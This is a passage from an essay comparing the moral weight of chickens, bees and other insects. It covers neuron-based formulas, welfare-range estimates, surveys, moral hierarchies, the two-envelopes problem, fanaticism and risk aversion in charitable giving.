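Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who has published many such calculations, reported in a comment on Brobin's post that an exponent of 0.188 nearly reproduces the welfare ranges in Fischer's book. At that exponent, doubling an animal's neurons raises its weight by only 14%, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by less than four. A chicken gets a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.40 in the book, and a bee gets 0.12.

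The book's estimates are already partly based on neuron data, so the match is not fully independent support for the book. Brobin suggested that the rest would follow neuron counts too, because the main model counts mental abilities and animals may need more neurons to have more abilities.

A researcher who had worked on Rethink Priorities' survey of moral intuitions replied to Grilo that the book covers only a few species, which differ so much in almost every respect that nearly any measure of size or complexity will correlate with the estimates. Telling the explanations apart would require studying animals that break the pattern, such as birds with small brains and densely packed neurons. Grilo agreed, and added that biologists often find power laws linking body size to other traits, so a formula based on brain mass would fit about as well. He thinks the choice of exponent matters much more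 than the choice of trait.

The formula may not even fit the book's figure for shrimp. A comment in the honey thread gives that figure as 8%, close to the 7.5% that the formula produces if a shrimp has a millionth as many neurons as a person. But another reader's list of the book's figures has 27%.

Grilo considers every exponent from 0 to 2 a reasonable guess. For shrimp, those exponents give welfare ranges from equal to a person's down to a trillionth of it. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute over welfare ranges, but it turns the dispute into a disagreement about one number, which makes it easier to see how far apart people are.

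### What people say when asked

Scott Alexander's Tumblr poll attracted attention because the answers followed neuron counts so closely. The median answers were that one person equals 500 chickens, 50 cows or 35 pigs. A person has about 320 times as many cortical neurons as a chicken, 53 times as many as a cow and 38 times as many as a pig. If intuition tracked a real feature of brains that well, it might deserve some trust.

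The fifty respondents were unusual. Of those who answered, 42% were vegetarian and 80% knew of campaigns urging people to eat beef instead of chicken for the animals' sake. Alexander had also asked people to skip the questions if they thought animals could never be weighed against humans.

David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities ran a larger version in 2019 with 526 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked how many of each animal have the same moral value as one adult human, and told respondents to write "no number" if they thought no number did. The table lists the answers from those who valued the animals most to those who valued them least.

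| Percentile of respondents | Chickens equal to one person | Lobsters equal to one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 1 |
| 20th | 7 | 10 |
| 30th | 20 | 50 |
| 40th | 100 | 200 |
| 50th | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60th | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 70th | no number | no number |

Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% of respondents valued one animal as highly as one person, and between 18% and 32% said no number of animals would be worth as much as one person. Some of the others gave numbers with dozens of digits.

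The median depends heavily on whether refusals are counted. For chickens, it is 1,000 if they are included and 50 if they are excluded. Excluding them is hard to defend, because it keeps only the people who value chickens most, and more people refuse for some species than for others. This choice explains much of the gap between Alexander's results and those of Tibbar, the commenter whose online workers had equated one person with only 25 chickens.

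The match with neuron counts was also less impressive than it first looked. Moss and Sleegers replaced people's answers with a ranking of the animals from 1 to 6, and the correlation with neuron counts stayed very high. People put chimpanzees above cows and cows above lobsters, and neuron counts follow the same order. Lobsters don't have a cortex, so their neuron figure was probably an extrapolation.

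Answers this scattered seem a poor basis for setting a weight. They have no average, because some respondents said "no number", and few people answered anywhere near the median. People also may not act on their answers. A commenter pointed out that the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime, which at the median adds up to one human life. Moss expected that people would value animals less if asked to choose between saving one person and saving some number of animals.

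A respondent who says that 1,000 chickens equal one person may be weighing lifespan, intelligence, the grief of relatives or loyalty to humans as well as intensity of feeling. Putting that number into a formula that has separate terms for some of these could count them twice.

The survey still shows that large groups hold both extremes, which, for anyone who gives weight to the views of people who disagree with them, counts against treating either as a mere eccentricity. It also shows campaigners which animals the public already cares about. Respondents distinguished surprisingly little between chickens and small invertebrates. Their medians were the same for chickens and lobsters, and 50 against 75 without the refusals. Both medians are imprecise, and the survey included no insects.

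### Giving some beings a higher status

These methods are all attempts to measure how much an animal can feel. A different kind of objection is that equal feelings do not count equally, even if the measurements are correct.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan is the best-known defender of this position. In *How to count animals, more or less* (2019), he argues that people count for more than animals and some animals for more than others. On this view, a person's pain is morally worse than a hen's pain of the same intensity. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains that in Kagan's view an individual's status depends on the psychological capacities it has, will or might have, or could have had.

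The phrase "could have had" preserves the standing of people with severe brain damage. A ranking based only on present abilities would put some of them below a pig, which almost nobody will accept. The phrase also distinguishes Kagan's view from speciesism, which favours humans because they are human. Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* popularised the charge of speciesism, regards it as a prejudice like racism. Kagan's *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) disputes Singer's argument and suggests that most people instead accept what he calls modal personism, which gives special weight to anyone who is a person or could have been one. Kagan isn't confident that the view can be defended, but thinks it deserves consideration.

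One of Kagan's arguments for a hierarchy starts from the view, which many people hold, that those with the worst lives have the strongest claim to help. A mouse's life contains much less welfare than almost any human life, so if mice have the same status as people, it seems we should help mice before nearly all people. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a lower status. Crummett (2020), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that a slightly modified version of this reasoning undermines Kagan's own theory.

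The review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) also rejects the premises that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that treating all welfare equally is too demanding. Its objection to the second seems especially strong, because a moral view can be both demanding and true. Rethink Priorities cites the critical reviews of Kagan's book as evidence that hierarchies are very hard to defend, but agrees that anyone who accepts a hierarchy could reasonably discount its figures.

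How the discount affects insects depends on which kind of hierarchy someone accepts. Speciesism gives full status to humans, and modal personism gives it to persons and those who could have been persons. Hens and bees are outside both groups, so their interests are discounted by the same proportion. Kagan's hierarchy has more levels. In his 2016 lectures he described animals as differing "from people, and from one another" in moral significance, and since status on his view follows psychological capacities, a hen should rank above a bee. On Rethink Priorities' medians, one hen is equal to 4.7 bees. If the hen's status were ten times the bee's, that number would rise to 47.

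Combining Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges with Kagan's theory would count some abilities twice, because many of the traits that widen an animal's welfare range, such as flexible learning, would also raise its status. Anyone combining them should probably use a narrower list of traits for one of them.

### If welfare is more than pleasure and pain

Rethink Priorities estimated that dropping hedonism would cut the animal figures by about two thirds. To reach this estimate, it imagined Tortured Tim, a man in extreme physical pain who still has the friends, knowledge and achievements that non-hedonists count as part of welfare. If pleasure and pain alone give people a range from −50 to 50, Tim is at −50.

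1. Tim's friendships and achievements don't make his life good while the torture lasts. They must therefore be worth less than 50, which takes the full range from 100 to at most 150.
2. Torture probably destroys some of these goods, such as the ability to act freely. If it destroys half of them, the whole set could be worth up to 100, and the range grows to 200.
3. There may be bads besides pain, such as being violated. If they mirror the goods, they add another 100, which makes 300.

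The human range is now three times as large. If chickens have none of these other goods and bads, a figure of 0.332 for chickens falls to 0.11. Rethink Priorities thinks tripling the human range is generous to its critics, but allows for a factor of ten to be cautious.

Most people will agree about Tim. The guess that torture destroys half the goods has much less support, and the answer depends heavily on it. If only one of ten equally important goods survived, the same steps would allow a range eleven times as large. Someone who thinks that extreme pain leaves a person almost nothing else could therefore accept the argument but reject the two-thirds figure.

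The comparison between hens and bees changes only if one of them has more of these other goods and bads. If hens could have a tenth of the human share of these goods and bads and bees had none, one hen would equal about 7.5 bees instead of 4.7.

The table puts these changes side by side. The figures for the flat discount and the graded hierarchy are illustrations.

| Change | Chicken | Bee | Bees equal to one chicken |
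|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 medians | 0.332 | 0.071 | 4.7 |
| Reject hedonism, cutting both by two thirds | 0.11 | 0.024 | 4.7 |
| Count every animal at a tenth for not being human | 0.033 | 0.0071 | 4.7 |
| Graded hierarchy: chicken at a half, bee at a twentieth | 0.17 | 0.0036 | 47 |
| Neurons, exponent 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.0034 | 15 |
| Neurons, exponent 1 | 0.0026 | 0.000012 | 220 |

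If, as Adelstein assumes, a day in the hive is a tenth as bad as a day in a chicken shed, a serving of honey does more harm than a serving of chicken as long as one chicken counts for fewer than about 116 bees. Of the changes in the table, only the neuron formula with an exponent of 1 reverses that result. A graded hierarchy could also reverse it, but only if the chicken's status were about 25 times the bee's.

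The rows that lower both animals' weights equally matter when the alternative is helping people. Rethink Priorities quotes an old Open Philanthropy estimate that campaigns for chickens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a year of a chicken's life counted as much as a year of a person's. A weight of 0.11 would reduce that to 1,100 times and the neuron weight of 0.0026 to about 26, so the campaigns would still do more good per dollar under either weight.

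The respondents who answered "no number" put every person ahead of any number of hens or bees, but that doesn't commit them to any ranking of hens against bees. If they had money to spend only on animals, they would still need some way to choose between them.

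## Averaging over uncertainty when the odds are small and the numbers huge

A donor who can't choose between these ways of weighing animals might average them. Suppose an insect's pain is a tenth as bad as a chicken's under one method and a ten-thousandth as bad under another, and the donor gives each method a 50% chance of being right. The average is about 0.05, so one chicken's pain counts as much as that of about 20 insects.

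The donor could also use the insect as the unit. One chicken is then worth either 10 or 10,000 insects, which averages 5,005. An insect now counts for about 0.0002 of a chicken, some 250 times less than before, though the donor has changed only the unit and learned nothing new about either animal.

The geometric mean (the square root of the two possibilities multiplied together) is about 316 insects per chicken in either unit. But it is zero if either possibility is zero, and most people think there is some chance that insects feel nothing.

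### The two envelopes problem

The difficulty is named after the two-envelopes puzzle in decision theory. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one. The other is equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, so it seems to hold 1.25 times as much on average, and you should switch. By the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is to treat the amount in your envelope as one fixed sum. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, you gain $10 by switching from the first or lose $10 by switching from the second.

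Brian Tomasik describes the moral version in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. You can spare either two elephants or one human from pain. For the sake of the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a person, and you give equal weight to counting heads and counting neurons. Sparing the elephants does either twice or half as much good as sparing the human, which averages 1.25 times as much. But sparing the human also averages 1.25 times as much good as sparing the elephants.

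Tomasik's answer depends on what you are unsure about. If you have decided what matters, such as the firing of particular neurons, but don't know how much of it happens in an elephant, your uncertainty is factual. You can then set the human's known value at 1, and the elephants' average of 1.25 is correct. If you are unsure whether to care about heads or neurons, your uncertainty is moral, and Tomasik thinks the two theories share no scale. Multiplying every value in a moral theory by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, but it lets that theory dominate any average. He prefers to imagine a parliament of moral views that bargain and split the resources.

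Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, met the same problem in 2018 when he compared two views about chickens. On one view, improving a chicken's life is worth more than 1% as much as improving a person's. On the other, it is worth nothing. If you measure in human lives and give the first view more than a 10% chance, a chicken is worth more than 0.1% of a person on average, which he thought would justify spending a great deal on chickens. If you measure in chicken lives, a person is worth either fewer than 100 chickens or an astronomical number, and even a 10% chance of the second view is enough to favour people. He found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

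### The case for measuring in human units

St. Jules (2024) offers such a principle in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. People value their own experiences directly. You know how bad a stubbed toe is because you have stubbed one, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion wouldn't make it hurt more or less. You don't know to what extent a chicken or a bee has something like that experience. On this account, most uncertainty about animals is factual, so Tomasik's own rule allows averaging over it, provided the human value stays fixed.

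St. Jules adds that a chicken might not matter at all. If there is any chance of that, the average number of chickens equal to one person is infinite, and the chicken unit is useless. This objection is stronger against an insect unit, since few people think the chance that insects feel nothing is close to zero.

In *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, a Rethink Priorities researcher uses similar reasoning to defend the group's estimates. The Moral Weight Project sets humans at 1 in every model and assumes hedonism throughout, so its models disagree only on the factual question of which traits indicate strong feelings. The defence doesn't extend to people who think extra neurons matter beyond how an experience feels, because that disagreement is moral.

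Using the human as the unit gives one answer when we compare hens with insects, but that answer depends on how our uncertainty about hens is related to our uncertainty about insects. Suppose the exponent in the previous section's neuron formula is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.

| Unit held fixed | Bees equal to one chicken, on average |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 |
| Chicken | 28 |
| Bee | 117 |

Bees fare best when the average is taken in human units. An exponent of 0.5 puts both animals much closer to people than an exponent of 1 does, so it accounts for 95% of the chicken's average and nearly all of the bee's. The Equality Model raises the insect figures in Rethink Priorities' 2024 book in the same way. Averaging in human units favours theories on which animals are like us.

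### Where the argument is weakest

Human experience doesn't provide a single unit of value. Someone may be unsure whether a certain pain matters twice or half as much as a certain thwarted desire, so the two envelopes problem arises even when comparing one person's experiences. St. Jules accepts this and suggests repeating the calculation for each human experience that could serve as the unit, then using something like Tomasik's parliament to settle any disagreement between the results. Since most of these units are human, St. Jules expects the results to remain fairly favorable to animals.

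A reader raised a more damaging objection in a comment on the Rethink Priorities researcher's post. The reader imagined a human and an alien adrift in space, with rescuers able to save only one. The human rescuer guesses that there is a 50% chance the alien has as many neurons as a person, a 25% chance it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance it has ten times as many. On average the alien has about three times as many neurons as a person, so the human rescuer saves the alien. The alien's friend makes the same guesses about the human and tries to save the human. The reader concluded that something must be wrong, because the two cases are exactly symmetrical.

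Another commenter described how this reasoning leads to a sure loss. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain has no reason to favour humans or aliens, and would accept a penny to help humans. Once that person has felt something, they use human experience as the fixed unit, decide that aliens matter more on average, and pay two pennies to help aliens instead. They lose money whatever their experiences turn out to be like.

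St. Jules replies that the two rescuers have different evidence, because each has experienced only one kind of suffering, and that they could avoid the waste by agreeing to trade. The Rethink Priorities researcher replies that a person with sensible prior beliefs about how strong experiences can be wouldn't face the sure loss. They would compare their own pain with what they had expected, and the result would determine whether they favoured the alien.

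The researcher's reply answers the paradox but exposes a gap in the method. As a commenter pointed out, nobody compares human pain with all the pains there could be. Knowing exactly what a burn feels like doesn't tell you whether human pain is strong or weak among them. If it is unusually strong, animals matter less than the averages suggest. Holding the human value fixed across every theory assumes that human experience gives no clue about which theory is right.

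The objection has less force in a choice between hens and bees. The person choosing belongs to neither species, so there is no counterpart rescuer who would reach the opposite answer. Human units also seem better than insect units, which would require dividing by zero if insects have no moral weight. Even so, a ranking that holds in human units but not in chicken units is fragile, and the case for insects is strongest where it holds in both.

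### A small chance of a very large harm

An unlikely possibility can dominate an average even when everyone agrees on the unit. Suppose a chicken has an 88% chance of being sentient and an insect 1%. If a sentient insect would feel a harm as strongly as a sentient chicken, 88 insects count for as much as one chicken. If it would feel only a hundredth as much, the number is 8,800.

Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, cites estimates that people kill about 70 billion chickens a year for food, not counting laying hens, and more than a trillion insects, or about 14 insects per chicken. At a 1% chance of sentience, the floor Rethink Priorities sets for invertebrates, farming would have to kill more than six trillion insects a year to match the chickens, even if insects felt as intensely as chickens. The number of farmed insects is therefore too small to put them first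 at that probability. At Duffy's 29% for black soldier flies, three insects match a chicken, so farmed insects far outweigh chickens, again assuming equal intensity. Wild insects are so much more numerous that they can outweigh chickens at either probability.

Clatterbuck uses two hypothetical projects of equal cost to show how large numbers can outweigh a low chance of sentience. One raises the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 to 50, a gain of 40,000 units. The other spares 100 million farmed shrimp a small harm, worth 0.01 units each if shrimp are sentient. With a 10% chance that they are, the expected gain is 100,000 units. That is two and a half times the gain from helping the people, although there is a 90% chance that the shrimp project achieves nothing.

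In one version of his view, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that the multiplication behind this example is morally required. People should multiply their confidence that a being is sentient by the value it would have if it were, and treat the result as its actual value. In 2023 he coined the term "rebugnant conclusion" for where such reasoning leads, a play on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. In both cases a very large number of very small quantities outweighs everything else.

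### Is this fanaticism?

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something good enough. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A gift of $2,000 to the first is certain to prevent one death from malaria. The second studies whether an exotic form of matter could run simulated minds in the distant future, and the same gift has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. The second charity has the higher expected value as long as that chance is above zero.

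Wilkinson admits that this verdict offends his own intuition, but argues that rejecting it is worse. His simplest argument is a sequence of trades. It seems reasonable to give up a sure benefit for a 90% chance of one a hundred times as large, and then to cut the chance by another tenth for a prize a hundred times larger again. After 44 such trades the chance is below 1%, and further trades shrink it towards zero. Anyone who wants to stop the sequence must refuse a trade that looks just as attractive as the ones before it.

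The other problems with avoiding fanaticism concern consistency. If extra good matters less and less as the total grows, so that no prize can be worth more than some limit, then the right choice today depends on how much good already exists. That includes how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which no donation can change. If we instead ignore chances below some threshold, a tiny difference in probability across that threshold can reverse a decision. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often fail to rank options the way they know they would if they learned more.

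In *Against anti-fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) reaches a similar result in a different way. He argues that the intuition against fanaticism, if taken in full generality, conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't be circular.

These arguments make it harder to dismiss small chances on principle, but a 1% chance isn't very small. It is 10⁹⁸ times as large as the chance in Wilkinson's example, and people fasten seat belts to guard against risks far smaller than 1%. So it is misleading to call concern for bees or black soldier flies fanatical when the people who feel it put the chance at 10% or more. The average respondent to the EA Survey somewhat agreed with doing so for ants. The label fits concern for mites, bacteria or rocks better. Clatterbuck points out that someone who gives even a tiny chance to panpsychism, the view that all matter is a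 little bit conscious, might have to put the welfare of rocks first because there are so many.

Helping insects differs from wearing a seat belt because the chances are tied together across animals. A driver makes thousands of trips, and the odds average out over all drivers. Black soldier flies either feel something or they don't, and the answer is the same for every larva on every farm. A funder who spends a hundred million dollars on them will therefore have helped either a huge number of sentient animals or none.

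### What risk aversion changes

Many people turn down gambles with a higher expected value than the safe option. Clatterbuck distinguishes three reasons for doing so, which favor different choices.

To model people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, Clatterbuck uses a method from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst one. Clatterbuck squares this probability, so a 50% chance counts as 25%. The worst outcome here is that shrimp are sentient and suffering in enormous numbers, so this kind of caution makes helping them more attractive.

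Others mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. For them, Clatterbuck squares the probability that the action makes a difference, so a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient counts as 1%.

The table shows each project's gain over doing nothing in the shrimp example. It adds a third project, which moves a million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 90% chance that chickens are sentient. It also corrects two errors in Clatterbuck's published figures that don't affect the ranking.

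| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 million chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |
| 100 million shrimp | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

Chickens rank first in every column because they are both numerous and probably sentient. Shrimp rank above people in the first two columns and below them in the last. A risk-neutral donor would favor shrimp over people if the chance that shrimp are sentient is above 4%, while a donor averse to achieving nothing would need it to be above 20%.

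The same squaring raises the number of insects that match one chicken from 88 to about 7,700 if insects have a 1% chance of being sentient, but only from 3 to 9 if the chance is 29%. Aversion to futility therefore defeats the case for insects if they are very unlikely to be sentient, but makes little difference if the chance is as high as Duffy's model suggests.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues criticised this attitude in 2022, arguing that someone who has it cares about being the one who does good, when they should care about how good the world is. Clatterbuck answers that a person could care about how many possible futures an action improves, whoever takes it. If a donation improves only 10 of 1,000 possible futures, it may be reasonable to prefer one that improves 900 of them by less. That seems a fair defence of giving the attitude some weight, though it doesn't show how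 much.

The attitude also changes with how many kinds of animal a donor backs. A donor who backs five kinds of invertebrate, each with a 10% chance of sentience, has a 41% chance of helping a sentient animal if the five chances are independent. They probably aren't independent, because if one kind of insect is sentient, the others are more likely to be too. Spreading the money then raises the chance of helping a sentient animal by less.

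The third reason is a dislike of acting on odds that nobody knows well. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in half of 1,000 tosses, and another has never seen the coin. Both say there is a 50% chance of heads, but the second may sensibly be slower to bet. Estimates for insects are like the second person's. Karnofsky has argued that ignoring the difference rewards ignorance, since rough guesses leave more room for enormous benefits. People who dislike ambiguity will tend to prefer projects for people or hens, or to fund research on whether invertebrates are sentient. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that disliking ambiguity also gives donors a good reason to divide their money between charities instead of backing only the most promising one.

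### The same attitudes with less artificial numbers

Clatterbuck's figures are invented. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy ran estimates for real and hypothetical projects through several formal models of risk. The scores below are powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000 and a score of 2 means at least 100. Each row uses its own unit, so scores can be compared only within a row.

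| Attitude to risk | Cage-free campaigns for hens | Less ammonia in shrimp ponds | Stunning shrimp before slaughter | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately averse to the worst outcomes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes and strongly to ambiguity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averse to achieving nothing, by rank of outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Averse to achieving nothing, by size of outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
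| Strongly averse to ambiguity about the difference made | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cage-free campaigns beat malaria nets by at least a factor of ten in almost every model and at almost every level of risk aversion. They failed only at the highest level of risk aversion in the model that weights outcomes by size, where a small chance of the campaigns doing harm cancelled out the good they did in most simulations. Duffy assumed that hens are 75% to 95% likely to be sentient and that a sentient hen's welfare range averages 0.29 of a person's. If the welfare range is only 0.01 to 0.04 of a person's, the campaigns probably still beat the nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

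The value of shrimp projects depends much more on the donor's attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral donor, the ammonia project does about 1,500 DALYs' worth of good per $1,000, compared with 30 for stunning and 19 for nets. But the project is hypothetical, and Duffy took its costs and chance of success from the estimates for stunning. A risk-neutral donor would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people instead of saving 10 for certain. For a donor who would need at least a 5% chance, the ammonia project and the nets are probably within a factor of ten of each other under one of the models.

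Duffy gave shrimp a 40% average chance of sentience and didn't model insects. Any aversion to achieving nothing should count more heavily against projects for insects with a lower chance of sentience than against shrimp projects. Aversion to the worst outcomes doesn't put shrimp above hens in the table, because billions of caged hens who almost certainly suffer are already a very bad outcome.

A donor can therefore put hens ahead of insects without claiming that insects matter less or feel less. The donor need only be somewhat unwilling to spend money on animals that may feel nothing. The LessWrong census suggests that many rationalists are at least wary of long shots.

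### Rejecting the premises because of the conclusion

About ten years ago the economist Bryan Caplan argued against concern for animals on the grounds that if all animals matter, bugs must matter too. Most people answered that bugs don't feel pain. In September 2026 he observed that many effective altruists now accept that bugs matter, and took this as evidence that they lack common sense.

Caplan's defence, as quoted by Veit (2026) in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, is that an argument should lead from obvious premises to a less obvious conclusion. In his view, if the conclusion is extremely hard to believe, its denial is extremely easy to believe, so the sensible response is to reject a premise. He thinks the most obvious premises come from common sense and need no argument of their own.

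Veit calls this pseudo-philosophy. He says Caplan labels concern for animals "extreme" without giving a reason, although more and more researchers think bees are sentient and the UK government has recognised that shrimp are. Veit is right that Caplan offers no evidence about insects, but his complaint doesn't address the logic of Caplan's argument, which is sound as far as it goes. Kagan's argument that mice must have a lower status than people has the same form, and Clatterbuck's example of the rocks also relies on drawing out a conclusion that readers will reject.

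The trouble with Caplan's argument is that an absurd conclusion shows only that some premise is false, not which one. Concern for chickens is only one of several premises needed to conclude that insects come before chickens. The table shows how a person's credences change if they start with the illustrative values in the middle column, treat the premises as independent, and then become certain that the premises can't all be true.

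| Premise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering of chickens matters | 95% | 94% |
| Insects can suffer | 30% | 20% |
| Small harms to many individuals add up without limit | 70% | 66% |
| A small chance of a huge harm counts in proportion | 60% | 55% |

Most of the doubt falls on the premises that were already shaky, and confidence in the premise about chickens barely changes. To reach Caplan's conclusion that the whole commitment to animal welfare is a mistake, a person would have to start out much less sure that chickens matter, which would need an argument about chickens.

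Fischer has made a related point, that the Moral Weight Project's animal-friendly results shouldn't surprise anyone. If equal welfare counts equally in every species and people should produce as much welfare as they can, animals were always likely to be a high priority, because tens of billions of them are treated badly. Lower welfare ranges wouldn't change this by much, since chicken campaigns came out ahead of global health charities even when weights were strictly proportional to neuron counts. Someone who dislikes the result should first question utilitarianism and the other moral assumptions, since the numbers for particular species affect it less.

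If Fischer's results follow mostly from the assumptions, they give those assumptions little independent support, and a reader who finds the results incredible has some reason to doubt the assumptions.

How strongly an intuition counts against a conclusion depends on whether we would have had a different intuition if the conclusion were true. The intuition that torturing a person is wrong has survived much reflection by people in very different positions. The intuition that insects don't matter would probably feel just as strong if they suffered terribly, because they are tiny, they make no sounds of distress that we recognise, and caring about them would be inconvenient. Intuitions about small chances also have a poor record. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, and others refused to pay anything to insure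 against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Rejecting a conclusion is more reasonable when there is separate evidence against it. Bacteria have no nervous system, so the 7% one of Rethink Priorities' models gave them is a good reason to distrust that model for very simple organisms, and to trust it less for insects. The case for rejecting a conclusion about bees is much weaker, now that experiments have shown them nursing a burned antenna and weighing heat against sugar.

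Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject and accept what that implies in other cases. Someone who denies that small harms add up must apply the same rule to small harms to people. Someone who ignores chances below 5% should also ignore them for pandemics. Someone who dislikes spending money on animals that may feel nothing has a consistent reason to pass over insects, but that reason doesn't apply to hens, and on Duffy's figures they should still fund cage-free campaigns before malaria nets.

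## Wild insects, their numbers and the side effects of farming

Anyone who adds up small harms and modest probabilities needs to know how many insects there are. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) gathers the main published counts. The table gives the number of animals alive at one time, and adds the estimate of managed honeybees used in the argument about honey.

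| Animals | Alive at one time | Uncertainty or year |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 27 billion, including 8.4 billion hens | 2023 |
| Farmed black soldier fly larvae and mealworms | 38 billion | 2022 |
| Managed honeybees | 1.4 to 4.8 trillion | 2017 |
| Ants in soil and leaf litter | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 to 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Termites in soil | 10¹⁷ | twofold |
| All soil arthropods | 10¹⁹ | twofold |
| Soil nematodes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | about 15% for topsoil, plus a guess for deeper soil |

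Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders and crabs. Nematodes are roundworms, most of them microscopic.

Farmed larvae outnumber chickens by only about 1.4 to 1 at any one time. The ratio of 14 to 1 in the previous section is higher because it compares deaths per year, and larvae live for only a few weeks. The 1.4 to 1 ratio is the better guide to suffering over a lifetime, while the 14 to 1 ratio is better for pain at slaughter. The 14 to 1 ratio is also uncertain. Hannah McKay and Sagar Shah estimated that people kill 1.12 trillion farmed broilers, fish, shrimp, black soldier flies and silkworms a year, of which fewer than a trillion are insects.

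Abraham Rowe, who co-founded a research charity for wild animals, estimated that farm pesticides kill between 100 trillion and 10 quadrillion insects a year. The low end is about 90 times McKay and Shah's total. But most of these insects would otherwise have died of something else within weeks, so the harm depends on how much worse poisoning is than the death it replaces, how much life the insects lose, and how many insects hatch afterwards.

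### The argument that insect suffering is the largest problem

The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Thinking Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Deal In The World Is Surprisingly Intuitive*. It has five main steps:

1. Our intuition that insects don't matter is unreliable. People have no natural empathy for insects, and caring about them is inconvenient.
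2. Insects may well suffer, and perhaps intensely. He reads the most detailed report on the subject as putting their suffering at 1% of human intensity or more, and at around 10% on average.
3. About 10¹⁸ insects are alive, or 100 million per person, and hundreds of billions die every second. If each death were only as bad as a punch in the face, the total would match punching everyone in the world a hundred times a second.
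4. Pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever the intelligence or species of the sufferer. He imagines a planet of creatures exactly like human babies who never grow up, and finds it absurd that their agony would matter little because their species never becomes rational.
5. Denying that tiny pains add up doesn't help, because insects' pains may not be tiny. Even a 1% chance that insects suffer a fifth as intensely as people would make them responsible, in expectation, for nearly all the world's extreme suffering.

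To correct for the size and strangeness of insects, he asks readers to imagine being the only ordinary person in a country of 100 million humans with insect minds, who starve in the streets and get eaten alive. He thinks nobody in that position would believe that their own life was most of what mattered in the country.

By "insect" he means any arthropod that is plausibly conscious, including shrimp and spiders. His figure of 10¹⁸ is reasonable if we leave out mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects), which make up about 95% of soil arthropods. The second step overstates the evidence, because the medians in Rethink Priorities' 2023 table are 1.3% for black soldier flies and 0.2% for silkworms, and both intervals start at zero.

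Correcting that step doesn't weaken the argument much, because there are about 37 million wild insects for every living chicken. If both lose the same share of their welfare range, the total loss is greater for insects unless one chicken counts for more than 37 million of them. Weighting in proportion to neurons makes one chicken count for about 2,000 insects, and squaring the neuron ratio raises that to 4 million, still well below 37 million. A sceptic needs to combine a formula that steep with a low probability that insects are sentient, or deny that small harms add up.

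In a comment on the post, Henry Howard asked why the argument stops at insects and doesn't go on to earthworms, krill or the mites that live on human skin. He also objected that the argument makes every other moral pursuit look meaningless. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he doubts those animals are conscious, though their interests still matter somewhat in expectation. Howard replied that the average person says the same about insects. Bentham's Bulldog's answer is especially weak for krill, which are crustaceans like the shrimp he already includes.

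Another commenter, Pete Rowlett, pointed out that insect suffering makes other causes relatively unimportant only if someone can help insects. If nobody ever could, it might not be a priority even if it were the worst thing in the world.

A third reader compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the chance that insects suffer is much higher than the chance that the mugger is telling the truth.

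The argument also leaves out pleasure. If wild insects experience more pleasure than suffering, the same 10¹⁸ animals could make insect life the largest good in the world.

### Whether wild insects have bad lives

Most animals produce many more young than can survive. A table in Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) lists 100 eggs for a female fruit fly, 75 to 200 for a housefly, and at least half a million per spawning for an oyster. In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed, so about 98 of the fruit fly's 100 die before breeding. Bentham's Bulldog's *Most animals have bad lives* (2025) argues that a life of a few days that ends in starvation or being eaten can't contain enough pleasure to make up for the death. Few people would accept ten minutes of torture for an extra week of life.

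An early death adds to the suffering in nature only if the animal can already suffer. Some of those young die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and most of the others die as larvae or nymphs, the stages for which the evidence of sentience is weakest.
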